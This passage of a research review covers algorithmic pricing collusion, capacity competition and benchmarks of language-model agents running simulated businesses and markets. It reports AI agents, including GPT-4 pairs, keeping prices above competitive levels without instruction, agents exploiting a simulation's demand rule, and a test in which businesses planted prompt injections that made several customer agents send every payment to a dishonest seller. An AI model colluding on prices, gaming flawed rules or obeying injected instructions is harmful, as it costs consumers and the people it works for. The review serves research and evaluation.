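- Thompson sampling keeps a range of plausible profits for each price, draws one value from each range and charges the price with the highest draw.
- UCB adds a bonus to the average profit of any price it has seldom tried, then charges the price with the highest total.

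Only UCB produced clearly high prices, and only when both sellers used it. UCB chooses prices with almost no randomness, so two copies tend to try the same prices at the same time, and neither learns how much it could gain by charging less than the other. The resulting prices jumped around within each run and differed widely between runs, so a firm could not have relied on them.

Prices ended near the Nash price in almost every mixture of two different algorithms. The main exception paired two versions of UCB, which shows that similar algorithms can keep prices high even if they aren't identical. When ten sellers were split between UCB and Exp3, prices stayed high only if most used UCB.

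The results for neural networks were much less reassuring. *By Fair Means or Foul* (Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues, 2024) tested two popular methods: DQN, which replaces the Q-learning table with a neural network, and PPO, which adjusts the pricing policy directly. The markets had three or five sellers. In some, every customer chose the cheapest offer, and in others, cheaper sellers attracted more customers but not all of them. Prices ended above the competitive level in all 90 runs. Hiding rivals' prices from each agent made little difference.

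Schlechtinger and colleagues sometimes found a profit index above 1, which should be impossible if a monopoly earns the most that the market can yield. In one example, one seller charged 1.01, barely above its cost of 1, and earned 0.66, while two others charged 1.75 and earned 12.46 each. The three earned 25.58 in total, more than the 25 that a monopoly charging one price would earn. These figures fit a rule in which the lowest price determines the number of customers, a third of whom still buy from the expensive sellers. The agents had learned to exploit the simulation's demand rule, so an index above 1 is weak evidence of how strongly real sellers would collude.

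All sellers in a given run used the same software. Schlechtinger and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that online shops would probably buy the leading product. If they are right, the mixed markets in which bandit algorithms competed well would be less typical.

The issue may be more serious for language models, because many firms can build agents on the same one. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds in a market with logit demand. The agents reached prices above the Nash level without any instruction to collude, and far sooner than Q-learning agents do. This happened with two versions of the prompt, but prices were higher when the prompt told agents not to undermine profitability than when it reminded them that lower prices usually bring more sales. Neither wording mentions cooperation,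 so a firm could raise its prices this way without intending to.

### Limited stock and a deadline

An airline has a fixed number of seats to sell before departure. Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi (2024), in *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets*, modeled this constraint in a two-seller market with logit demand. Each seller has 8,800 tickets to sell over 20 rounds, with 1,000 potential customers in each round. If one seller runs out, its customers can buy from the other.

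Limited stock raises prices even without collusion, because undercutting a rival is less attractive to a seller that cannot serve many more customers. Friedrich and colleagues put the competitive price with limited stock at $1.693. For the same demand and costs but unlimited stock, *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2024) gives a Nash price of $1.473 and a monopoly price of $1.925. If the profit index kept the unlimited-stock Nash profit as its zero point, two sellers charging $1.693 would score about 0.7, as high as some of the Q-learning pairs that appeared to collude.

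Friedrich and colleagues recalculated both ends of the index for their market. On this index, PPO agents averaged 0.43 and DQN agents 0.23. They describe this as less collusion than studies of the standard model find, and attribute it to the harder task. Their index also combines the two sellers' results differently, so the figures are not directly comparable with those from the standard model. Even an index of 0 corresponds to a ticket price of $1.693 in this market, so the lower index does not mean cheaper tickets.

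The deadline should have prevented collusion altogether, by the same backward reasoning that rules it out for juice shops that know which day is their last. But the DQN agents raised prices together early in the selling period and undercut each other near the close, as if the reasoning applied only to the last few rounds. Longer selling periods led to more collusion, which fits the idea that a threat needs time to work. Smaller stocks led to less collusion, because they bring the competitive price closer to the monopoly price and leave the agents less room to coordinate.

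The forced price cut had a much weaker effect than in the original experiment. When Friedrich and colleagues made one DQN agent deviate in the first or ninth round, the other reacted only slightly, and both soon returned to high prices. Over the whole selling period, the deviating agent neither gained nor lost from the deviation, and its rival lost 0.2% of its profit. The agents therefore had no incentive to deviate, but because the reaction was so small, it is hard to attribute the high prices to the threat of a price war.

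Deng and colleagues seem to offer stronger evidence that limits on supply encourage collusion. They tested five algorithms in a market where all customers chose the cheaper seller, first with unlimited capacity and then with a cap on how much each seller could supply. One version of PPO priced competitively in 46% of runs without the cap, but no algorithm did so in any run with it.

The comparison depends on a questionable benchmark, however. Deng and colleagues take the competitive price to be zero, the sellers' cost, with or without the cap. Under their demand rule, buyers want 1 unit in total at a price of zero, and each seller can supply only 0.6. If one seller charges zero, the other can charge 0.20, sell 0.2 units to the remaining customers and make a profit of 0.04, so it is not an equilibrium for both to charge zero. In equilibrium, the sellers choose prices at random between about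 0.07 and 0.20. DQN's average price in this market was between 0.15 and 0.20. Deng and colleagues count this as collusion, although ordinary competition could produce it.

### Which conclusions carry over

The most robust finding is that pricing software can keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. The effect appears with several kinds of algorithm, with more than two sellers, with hidden prices, and with limited stock and a deadline. But most of the bandit algorithms never showed it, and the Q-learning algorithms no longer showed it against new rivals.

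The claim that punishment explains these high prices is weaker than the original experiment suggests. It fits Q-learning algorithms that trained together, but it fits less well where agents barely react to a price cut, and not at all where their final policies ignore rivals' prices. Customers pay the higher price either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. If threats keep prices high, hiding rivals' prices should lower them, but Schlechtinger and colleagues found that it hardly did.

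Whether PPO or DQN is more collusive appears to depend on the study. In the logit market without stock limits, Deng and colleagues found that PPO priced competitively in 76% of runs when it could choose any price, compared with 38% for DQN. But PPO was the more collusive of the two in the airline market, and the more profitable in the markets of Schlechtinger and colleagues. A firm or regulator relying on the logit result would have worried about the wrong algorithm in either of the other markets. However, the three teams also trained their agents differently, and the gap between PPO and DQN in the logit market nearly vanished when PPO had to choose from a fixed list of prices, as it did in the airline market. Market features may therefore explain only part of the reversal.

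### Whether a competitive result in a simple market is reassuring

Bichler and colleagues raise a possible defence of the simple model. If algorithms fail to collude against the same rival in the same market over thousands of rounds, they are unlikely to collude in a real market, where demand and competitors keep changing. Deng and colleagues, however, suggest that collusion in a simple model may well be a concern in real markets.

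The defence has some merit, because collusion requires each seller to learn how the others will respond, and frequent change makes that harder. For example, pairs of Q-learning algorithms that colluded in the simple model stopped when they were matched with unfamiliar opponents, a change that any real market would bring. This result is also a reason to treat the inference by Deng and colleagues with caution.

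But complexity can also keep prices high without coordination, by slowing the learning that would lower them. Bichler and colleagues ran an experiment in which one seller had the market to itself for 50,000 rounds before a second joined for the remaining 200,000. They tested Exp3 and Thompson sampling, both of which reach the Nash price quickly when two sellers start together. The first seller lowered its price as soon as the second arrived, but neither algorithm reached the competitive price before the run ended. As a monopolist, the first seller had learned that low prices earn little, so it had almost stopped trying them.

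Bichler and colleagues prove that a class of bandit algorithms ends up at or near the Nash price in three standard versions of the model, even if the sellers enter at different times. The proof covers a slower form of Exp3 than the one in this experiment, and it does not establish how quickly prices fall. In a market where costs and rivals change every few months, prices might never have time to reach that level.

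The most realistic test by Bichler and colleagues modeled the American breakfast cereal market, with five firms selling 24 products and a separate algorithm pricing each one. Each algorithm optimized the total profit of the firm that owned its product. With Exp3, prices rose steeply and then fell steadily, more slowly in one of the two local markets than in the other. With Thompson sampling, about half of the runs in one market ended with high prices, although it had priced competitively in every two-seller market. The researchers again suspect slow learning, because each algorithm's profit depends on 23 other prices that are also changing. They ran each version only five times, so the split between high and low prices is a rough estimate. When each algorithm instead optimized only its own product's profit, Thompson sampling reached competitive prices fairly quickly.

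## Cash, stock and commitments that carry over from day to day

The sellers in the airline experiment began with a fixed number of tickets and could not buy more. Most shops have to keep buying stock with money from earlier sales, and the stock may arrive late. A shop's decisions today therefore limit what it can do tomorrow, which makes a market a stochastic game.

A juice shop's best price now depends on how many bottles it has left. If the rival charges $3, a shop with plenty of stock earns most at $2.50. A shop with only 20 bottles earns most at $3.50, the price at which exactly 20 customers want one. It earns $50 at that price, compared with $30 at $2.50.

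Delivery delays also make the timing of orders matter. Suppose an order takes two days to arrive, and a shop that sells 40 bottles a day has 80 left this morning. If it orders now, the new bottles arrive just as the old ones run out. If it sells as usual and orders tomorrow, it has nothing to sell on the third day and loses $80 of profit, whatever price it posts.

Cash and reputation carry over in the same way. A shop with $30 in the till can order only 30 bottles, and customers who find the shelves empty may not come back. The shop also cannot undo some moves, such as paying a supplier that never delivers.

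### Two shops with 40 bottles a day

Suppose each juice shop can sell at most 40 bottles a day. When shop A cuts its price from $3 to $2.33 and B stays at $3, 67 customers want A's juice, but A can serve only 40 of them. A earns $53.30 instead of the $80 it earned at $3. Some of the 27 customers it turns away may buy from B, so B earns between $53.30 and $80.

| | B charges $2.33 | B charges $3 |
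|---|---|---|
| A charges $2.33 | 53.3, 53.3 | 53.3, 53.3 to 80 |
| A charges $3 | 53.3 to 80, 53.3 | 80, 80 |

For both A and B, charging $3 is never worse than charging $2.33, so the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma. Neither shop would gain by moving from $3 to any other price, because a lower price sells no extra bottles and a higher one loses too many customers.

As in the airline market, the limit on supply has raised the competitive price itself, here to $3, so neither shop needs a threat or an agreement to charge that price.

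### Choosing capacity before price

This example is just another payoff table as long as each shop's stock is fixed at 40 bottles. But firms decide how much capacity to build, and those decisions determine which table they will play.

Suppose each shop can prepare to sell either 40 or 48 bottles a day before it opens, at no extra cost. Each then charges the highest price at which it sells everything. The daily profits are:

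| | B prepares 40 | B prepares 48 |
|---|---|---|
| A prepares 40 | 80, 80 | 74.7, 83.2 |
| A prepares 48 | 83.2, 74.7 | 76.8, 76.8 |

The shops again face a dilemma, now over capacity. Each shop does better by preparing 48 bottles whatever the other does, so both prepare 48, charge $2.60 and earn $76.80. This is the Cournot result, although the shops compete on price.

Two AI agents could therefore keep prices high by both building too little. Researchers who looked only at prices would find nothing wrong, because $3 is the competitive price when each shop has 40 bottles.

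The capacity table is also a matrix, so the objection can be raised again, but its numbers come from working out the price competition that follows each choice of capacity. In a matrix game the experimenter has already done this work, which an agent in a market has to do itself.

David Kreps and José Scheinkman proved a general version of this result in 1983, in *Quantity Precommitment and Bertrand Competition Yield Cournot Outcomes*. In their model, two firms with identical products choose their capacities, see each other's choice and then set prices. The firms build just enough capacity to produce the Cournot quantities and charge the Cournot price, rather than pricing at unit cost as they would in Bertrand's model. Each firm limits its capacity because it knows that extra capacity would force prices down later.

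The result depends on capacity being hard to change. If the juice shops could add bottles whenever they liked, undercutting would be profitable again and the price would return to $2.33. The result also depends on which customers get the cheaper product when there isn't enough for everyone. Kreps and Scheinkman assumed that it goes to those who value it most. Carl Davidson and Raymond Deneckere showed in 1986 that competition tends to be fiercer under other rationing rules.

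### Twenty retailers bidding for stock

*Market-Bench* uses the same order of moves with 20 retailers, each run by a different language model. In each round, the agents first bid for eight products in an auction where winners pay what they bid. Then they set retail prices and write a slogan of up to 25 words. Money and unsold stock carry over to the next round, and an agent whose funds fall below zero goes bankrupt.

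Every buyer has a hidden description, such as thrifty or ethical, and is more likely to notice a seller whose slogan resembles that description. The buyer then chooses the cheapest seller it has noticed that still has stock.

Each agent started with 22,500 in cash, and a run lasted six rounds. Over ten runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro made an average profit of 36,589, Gemini 2.5 Flash made 26,104 and GPT-4o made 7,619, while half of the models made less than 2,000. Qwen3 30B-A3B never produced a valid bid, so it had nothing to sell. In a published example, even Gemini 2.5 Pro bids 22,545 in total, 45 more than it has. The rules do not allow such a bid, but the agent can correct it in a second round of bidding.

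Getting stock mattered far more for profit than advertising it. Profit had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the share of demand an agent could fill, but only 0.16 with how well its slogans matched the buyers. Some of the correlation with filled demand is inevitable, because a retailer with nothing to sell cannot make a profit. The weak correlation with slogan match suggests that the slogans, the benchmark's main novelty, had little effect on how the models ranked.

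*Market-Bench* attributes the widening gap between agents to a snowball effect, in which early profits pay for later bids. This is plausible, but better models would also pull ahead if they made better decisions in every round. Giving randomly chosen agents extra cash at the start would show how much an early lead helps, apart from the quality of an agent's decisions.

### Running a shop for a year

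In most of the longer benchmarks, one agent runs a business without rival agents. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* describes one such benchmark, made by the AI testing company Andon Labs, in which the agent runs a vending machine. The agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee and goes bankrupt if it misses ten days of fees. It finds suppliers online and negotiates with them by email. Some suppliers charge unreasonable prices or switch the goods, deliveries can be late, and the agent cannot reverse a payment.

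According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a model's score is the money it has left after a simulated year, averaged over five runs. *Vending-Bench* (2026) lists Gemini 3 Pro as the leader in late November 2025, with $5,478. Stronger models have appeared since, and in a version with competing machines Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would score about $63,000, but this figure does not come from people playing.

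*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) did test people. It simulates an online store that can list up to 50 products at a time from a catalogue of 98,843. The products and their daily demand come from 1688, a Chinese wholesale site owned by Alibaba, where several of the researchers work. The agent can act every 12 hours for 365 days.

The store holds no stock. When a customer places an order, the store pays the supplier immediately but receives the customer's money only after delivery and a further wait of up to a week. This can take almost 12 days even without unusual delays. The store starts with RMB 2,000 in cash, enough for 40 orders of a product that costs RMB 50, so an agent that sells too much too soon can run out of money.

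Reputation carries over through the store's rating, which starts at 4.0. By the published formula, one bad review at the start lowers the rating to 3.73 and cuts demand for every product by a fifth. Three normal orders are enough to restore demand. Qwen3.7-Max reacted to one early bad review by changing the prices of 40 products.

Shi and colleagues ran eight models three times each in two agent frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools. ReAct is a minimal framework, while Hermes adds memory, planning and the ability to run code. These are the average final assets for some of them:

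| Store run by | Final assets (RMB) | Orders | Profit margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 217,610 | 9,442 | 35% |
| Qwen3.7-Max, Hermes | 59,460 | 1,929 | 47% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Hermes | 52,930 | 3,251 | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ReAct | 40,890 | 996 | 51% |
| Simple program | 24,480 | 1,605 | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ReAct | 6,560 | 450 | 42% |

The best combination of model and framework, Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes, reached 27.3% of the human average. That average is imprecise because it comes from three people with no experience of online selling, who each completed only one run. But the error would have to be very large to account for the gap, and experienced merchants might do better than these three did.

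People won by selling more, at a lower margin than most of the models. As their cash grew, they moved into more expensive products, while GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6 stayed with cheap ones. People also chose products to suit the season. In June their average listed product was in higher demand than 56% of the catalogue, and by December that figure had risen above 80%. The models improved less, or less consistently.

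*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) simulates a software company for 500 days. The agent starts with $1 million and no customers, and its score is the cash it has at the end. It sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large customers. Revenue arrives on billing cycles, research takes days or weeks, and a drop in quality leads to cancellations later. The competitors are part of the simulation's rules, and they copy general product improvements quickly but improvements aimed at one group of customers more slowly.

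Even when Chen and colleagues counted only the best of each model's three runs, only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished with more than $1 million. A program with fixed rules beat all the models. Claude Opus 4.8 built a larger customer base than Claude Fable 5 but had lost all its customers by the middle of the simulation.

Growth alone is a poor measure of an agent's performance. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), which also simulates a year of online retail, GPT-5.6 Sol grew its starting money about 14-fold. In MerchantBench it grew its cash and deposit about 18-fold, which was still far less than the novices' 73-fold. A small store in a large market can grow quickly even with mediocre management, so a benchmark needs a reference policy or human results to show how much better an agent could have done.

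### Investments that take years to pay off

Business schools used simulations to teach strategy long before researchers used them to test AI. In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) tested 34 language models on one of these simulations, Back Bay Battery, and compared the results with the first attempts of 249 MBA students.

The player manages a battery company for eight years. An established battery brings in about 80% of revenue at first, but its sales fall around the fourth year. A newer technology could replace it, but only after several years of focused research, and the money is lost if the breakthrough never comes. Each year the player sets prices, forecasts sales and divides a research budget, which cannot exceed 3% of forecast revenue. A higher forecast therefore allows more research, but the company fires the player if actual sales are 50% below forecast in any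 year.

Allen and McDonald gave equal weight to total profit, total revenue and the new technology's revenue in the final year. OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest, and o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash also beat the student average. Newer and generally stronger models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, scored below the students. GPT-5 made high profits from the old battery but spent too little on the new one, and in one explanation it proposed stopping all research on the new technology.

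Whether this is a failure of strategy depends partly on the scoring. The prompt did not specify what to maximise, and two of the three measures reward revenue. A company that wanted the most profit over eight years might have been satisfied with GPT-5's results.

Allen and McDonald repeated the test with instructions that emphasised the new technology. GPT-5 improved only slightly, so a misunderstood goal is probably not the whole explanation. With the same instructions, o3-mini did much worse because it spent so much on the new technology that it lost money and was fired early.

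Back Bay Battery is widely used in teaching, so models may have read about it. Four of six models could describe it in detail. Allen and McDonald therefore renamed the company, products and customers and rewrote the introduction. When asked about the simulation using only its new name, none of the six could give useful advice. But a model that sees the whole disguised case might still recognise it from its story, just as it might recognise a relabelled matrix game from its payoffs.

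The main benchmarks differ in what an agent cannot easily undo and in whether it faces other agents:

| Benchmark | Length | What is hard to undo | Rival agents | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | 1 year | Payments to suppliers | None | Estimate of a strong human strategy |
| Market-Bench | 6 rounds | Stock bought at auction | 19 | The other agents |
| MerchantBench | 1 year | Cash tied up in orders, store rating | None | Three people and a simple program |
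| CEO-Bench | 500 days | Research spending, lost customers | None | A program with fixed rules |
| Back Bay Battery | 8 years | Research spending | None | 249 students |

MerchantBench handles carried-over state best, because it models delayed payment and reputation in detail and includes both human and programmed baselines. But its demand formula doesn't include rivals' prices, so it cannot test how an agent competes. Market-Bench does test competition, but it lasts only six rounds, which leaves little time for an early mistake to do lasting damage.

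### Weak strategy or lapses of memory

An agent could score low after a simulated year because it chose a bad strategy, or because it chose a good one and lost track of it. The difference matters to a firm because better record-keeping could fix only the second problem.

Language models can read only a limited amount of text at once, and a year of business produces far more. In Vending-Bench 2, the agent sees about 69,000 tokens (short pieces of text) from a record of many millions, and it can write notes and set reminders. In MerchantBench's ReAct framework, a model whose history reaches 160,000 tokens gets a reminder to save important information. The software then deletes all but the latest 30,000 tokens.

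Some failures are clearly lapses of memory. On day 282 of one MerchantBench run, Qwen3.7-Max misremembered the simulation's end date as day 285. It stopped replacing products with 83 days left, and noticed the mistake only when the simulation continued. The Decoder reported that agents in the original Vending-Bench similarly forgot orders or wrongly believed that a delivery had arrived. These failures occurred regardless of the size of the context window (the amount of text a model can read at once), so a larger window alone would probably not prevent them.

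Other results are hard to explain by forgetting. In *E-Commerce Bench*, GPT-5.5 went bankrupt as early as day 17 in two runs, before it had received any money from sales. In Back Bay Battery, the model has little to remember, because a program sends it the current data every year and it makes only eight sets of decisions. GPT-5 still neglected the new technology.

Inattention cannot explain much of the gap in final assets between GPT-5.6 Sol with ReAct and the human participants in MerchantBench. The model ended the year with less than a fifth of the humans' assets, although it made 7,257 tool calls, compared with 8,311 for the humans. Even in its least active month, it used its tools in 99.4% of the periods when it could act. With Hermes instead of ReAct, the same model was less active but earned more.

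The two problems can also make each other worse. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly decided that removing weak products would send more customers to the rest, when demand for each product was independent. It recorded the idea in its memory and kept acting on it, and the store shrank from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. A better memory would only have preserved the mistake. In another run, Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 that its store could not recover, and it did nothing in most of the remaining periods. This inactivity began with a bad judgement, though from the agent's activity alone it would look like a lapse of attention.

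Shi and colleagues distinguish agents that gradually stop managing the store from those that stay active but follow a poor strategy. The Kimi run shows that counting actions cannot always distinguish the two. Comparing the frameworks does not distinguish them either. Average final assets were 53% higher with Hermes than with ReAct, but Hermes adds planning and code as well as memory, and any of these could have caused the difference.

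A fixed program never forgets its rules, so its results help show how much consistency matters. The one in MerchantBench checked the store daily, dropped products that had stopped selling and used the market report to replace them. It outearned six of the 16 combinations of model and framework, but made only 11% of what people earned. Consistency therefore helps but is far from enough. A program also beat every model in CEO-Bench, but that result is harder to interpret because the program's designers may have used their knowledge of how the simulation works.

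A more direct test would be to pause a run halfway and give a fresh copy of the same model an accurate summary of the business. If the fresh copy did much better than the original over the remaining days, the original had probably lost track of something. If the fresh copy made the same mistakes, the strategy would be the more likely cause. The summary would have to contain only facts that the original could have known, or the fresh copy would have an unfair advantage.

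Both copies should also face the same random events. A shared seed may not ensure this, because in many simulations one extra action changes every random event that follows. Chen and colleagues largely avoid this by generating the random events for each part of the simulation separately. With the same seed, an agent's market research always uncovers new customer groups in the same order, whatever the agent does elsewhere in the business.

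Researchers could also ask the model to write its strategy as a program to run the store. In MerchantBench, GPT-5.6 Sol already did this for its opening prices. It charged 1.7 times the cost or the cost plus RMB 6, whichever was higher, and rounded up to a price ending in 0.9. If such a program ran the store for the whole year and earned more than the model did when making each decision itself, the difference would roughly measure how much money the model lost through its lapses. This estimate would be too low if the model also made useful changes during the year that its program could not.

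## Buyers, hidden quality and private information

The juice shops don't interact with customers. Their sales depend only on the two prices, so describing the juice well, answering a question quickly or hiding a fault wouldn't affect sales.

### Three ways to simulate buyers

Designers of simulated markets represent buyers with a demand formula, with scripted shoppers or with AI agents.

A formula such as logit demand always produces the same sales from the same prices, but sellers can compete only on what the formula includes, usually just price. A badly chosen formula can also distort the results, as it did when the agents in Schlechtinger and colleagues' study earned more than a monopoly should.

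Scripted shoppers, small programs that follow fixed rules about where to look and what to buy, bring chance into the market. In the earlier logit example, when two shops both charge $1.50, each attracts 47% of consumers. If 30 shoppers a day choose with those odds, each shop averages 14 customers but usually gets between 11 and 17. A shop that cuts its price by ten cents gains three customers a day on average, which an agent could easily mistake for luck.

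Scripts can also limit how many sellers each shopper compares. Karten, Crow and Jin (2026), in *Agent Bazaar*, simulated five firms that sell the same product for a year. A language model runs each firm, setting its price and ordering stock every day. About 30 shoppers arrive daily, look at one, three or five firms picked at random, and buy from the cheapest they see. If all five prices differ and no firm runs out of stock, the customers divide as follows:

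| Firms each shopper sees | Cheapest firm | Second | Third | Fourth | Most expensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When shoppers saw three firms, 87% of the firms run by Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt, as did 67% of those run by GPT-5.4. Average prices in those markets ended at more than three times cost because the surviving firms had little competition. None of the firms run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 went bankrupt, and they charged about twice their cost. Each figure comes from only three runs, but the models clearly behaved differently with the same shoppers.

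Karten and colleagues then told some firms to keep their price above cost whatever their competitors did. This worked well when shoppers saw only one firm. When shoppers saw all five, more than 65% of firms failed with every model, even when all five had been given the instruction.

Karten and colleagues blame the failures on firms that undercut each other until they sell at a loss. When shoppers see every price, the shopping rule may explain much of the result, because the cheapest firm takes every customer. Each firm pays $2 a day plus 5% of its cash, so under the published rules a firm with no sales would use up its initial $500 in 51 days without ever selling below cost. If shoppers had different tastes, the more expensive firms would keep some customers, and more of those firms might survive.

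If AI agents do the buying, a seller can also compete through what it writes and how fast it replies, but the researcher loses some control. A fixed seed no longer guarantees the same purchases, because a language model can respond differently to the same message, and its maker may later change or withdraw it. A seller's success may also depend on how one particular model tends to respond.

| Buyers | What a seller can use | Control and repeatability |
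|---|---|---|
| Demand formula | Price, and anything else in the formula | Researchers can usually calculate the equilibrium and repeat a run exactly |
| Scripted shoppers | Also stock, visibility and differences between shoppers | The equilibrium is harder to find, but a seed can fix the shoppers' choices |
| AI agents | Also descriptions, answers, speed and deception | Replies vary between runs, and results may hold for only one model |

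### How hidden quality can stop trade

Buyers and sellers usually know different things. A seller knows its costs and the condition of its goods, and a buyer knows what it needs and how much it can pay. Economists call this private information.

In 1970, the economist George Akerlof used the example of used cars to show that private information about quality can destroy a market. The same thing can happen with used bicycles. Suppose equal numbers of owners have bikes worth $100, $200, $300 and $400 to them. Buyers value every bike 20% more than its owner does, at $120, $240, $360 and $480, so every bike should be sold.

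If buyers cannot tell the bikes apart, they will pay at most $300, the average value to them. The owners of the $400 bikes refuse to sell at that price. Without those bikes, the average falls to $240, and the owners of the $300 bikes withdraw too. The average is then $180, which is too low for the owners of the $200 bikes. Only the worst bikes remain, and they sell for between $100 and $120.

If all four kinds of bike had sold, each set of four would have created $200 of gains. Now it creates $20. Nobody has lied or made a mistake, and the owners of good bikes would gladly prove their quality if they could. But the collapse depends on how much buyers value the bikes. If they valued each one 60% more than its owner does, the average bike would be worth $400 to them and every bike would sell.

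A payoff table that both players know cannot test whether an agent understands this. If the table lists the value of each bike, the buyer never has to wonder why an owner is willing to sell. An experimenter could instead enter averages, for example that a bike offered at $300 is worth $240 to a buyer on average. But to calculate that average, the experimenter must work out which owners would sell at $300, which is the reasoning the test should require of the agent.

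### Fraudulent sellers in a used car market

*Agent Bazaar* includes a second market, named after Akerlof's lemons, in which 12 sellers offer used cars to 12 buyers over 50 rounds. Language models write the listings and decide what to buy. Each buyer sees up to five listings per round, each with a description, a price and the seller's reputation, and can buy at most one car.

One dishonest seller operates several of the 12 accounts. It has only poor cars, worth $5,000 each, and advertises them as better ones. A buyer who pays $45,000 for a car advertised as perfect loses $40,000. Buyers vote on each purchase, and an account's reputation is the share of its last ten votes that were positive. When a dishonest account's reputation falls below 0.3, the seller replaces the account with a new one that starts at 0.8.

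Dishonest accounts received less than 5% of sales revenue when there were three of them, and 10% to 17%, depending on the buyers' model, when there were nine. Those nine made up 75% of the accounts, so the buyers avoided most of the fraud. They could still lose money overall, because buyers gain little on an honest car, which sells for close to its value. The best deal on a perfect car saves a buyer $7,500, so one $40,000 mistake cancels out the savings from at least five such purchases.

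Buyers did not consistently use sellers' reputations to spot dishonest accounts, though the reputations were a useful warning. Honest sellers kept nearly perfect reputations, while dishonest accounts fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. When Karten and colleagues told buyers to consider reputation and compare each price with the usual range for the claimed quality, the dishonest share of revenue fell by about 30% in a market with six fake accounts, and buyers roughly broke even.

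Buyers made about ten bids per round when three accounts were dishonest and six when nine were. The number of honest sellers also fell from nine to three, which would reduce trade even if every buyer could see the quality of every car, so the drop in bids may not be the collapse Akerlof described. In his argument, honest owners leave because the price is too low for them. An experiment closer to his would let sellers decide whether to offer their cars.

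### AI agents that shop for people

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) puts AI agents on both sides of a market and follows each purchase from search to payment. The simulation, built mainly at Microsoft, covers restaurants and building contractors. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses.

A customer might ask their agent for a particular dish at a restaurant with live music. The agent searches for businesses and gets a list of names and short descriptions, then messages some of the businesses to ask about menus, prices and features. A business agent can reply with a formal offer, which the customer's agent accepts by paying. At the start, the customer's agent does not know which businesses meet the request, and the businesses do not know the customer's budget.

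A purchase has value to the customer only if it meets every requirement. The customer then gains twice the average price of the requested items, minus the price paid. For example, if a customer wants a dish that costs $11 on average from a restaurant with live music, and the agent buys it from one for $10, the customer gains $12. If the restaurant has no live music, the customer loses the $10. Bansal and colleagues add up these gains and losses, and can compare the total with the best possible one because they created the customers and businesses.

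With an ordinary keyword search, the stronger models outperformed a rule that picked the cheapest restaurant serving the right dish without checking for features such as live music. When the search instead returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total. Much of the benefit probably came from asking simple questions, because one missing feature makes a purchase worthless.

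Longer lists of search results made the agents' choices worse. When the list grew from three businesses to 100, the customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have worsened its result. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted them all, but this did not improve its customers' results. A scripted shopper in *Agent Bazaar* always finds the lowest price on its list, so a longer list can only help it. A simulation with such shoppers would not reveal this weakness in AI buyers.

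The agents also strongly preferred the first offer they received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. They rarely accepted the third. A juice shop that replied second to such buyers could cut its price and gain almost no customers. Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses might invest in faster replies rather than better products or lower prices.

How much this habit costs customers is less clear. A customer loses nothing by taking the first of several identical offers, and has reason to wait only if a later one might be better. A more informative test would make the second offer cheaper by a known amount and measure how large the discount must be before agents wait for it.

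Bansal and colleagues also let businesses put misleading text in their descriptions. Some cited fake awards or reviews, and others warned that nearby restaurants caused food poisoning. Others used prompt injections, which were fake system instructions for the customer's agent to choose a particular business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by these tactics, and GPT-4.1 mostly resisted them. Prompt injections often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the dishonest business. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may react differently.

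Of the simulations with invented customers, *Magentic Marketplace* handles private information best. Each side has information that the other must ask for, and the best possible result is known. But it tests buyers better than sellers. Its agents do not learn from earlier sales, so a business cannot raise its prices after discovering that fast replies win customers. *Agent Bazaar* gives its firms time to learn this kind of lesson, but the shoppers in its year-long market are scripted and consider only price.

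### Traders who see only prices

In a double auction, buyers post bids and sellers post asking prices, and a trade occurs when a bid is at least as high as an asking price. Many stock exchanges work this way. The traders cannot send messages, so they learn about one another only through prices. In Smith's 1962 experiments, people trading this way quickly found the equilibrium price.

*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated one of his designs with language models. Each of the 11 buyers and 11 sellers has a private reservation price, the most a buyer should pay or the least a seller should accept. These prices run from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. In equilibrium, six units sell at $2.00, and the traders together gain $7.50. The sixth trade adds nothing to this gain, because its buyer and seller both have a reservation price of $2.00.

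Each market lasted five rounds, and every trader could trade once per round. Up to 300 times a round, the software chose a trader at random and let it post a price. Three models were tested in ten such markets each, and in every market a single model played all 22 roles.

| Traders | Typical distance from $2.00, round 1 | Typical distance from $2.00, round 5 | Trades, round 5 | Share of possible gains, round 5 |
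|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Smith, 1962) | 24 cents | 7 cents | 6 | Not reported |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 55 cents | 23 cents | 6.2 | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40 cents | 31 cents | 3.5 | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49 cents | 56 cents | 4.1 | 72% |

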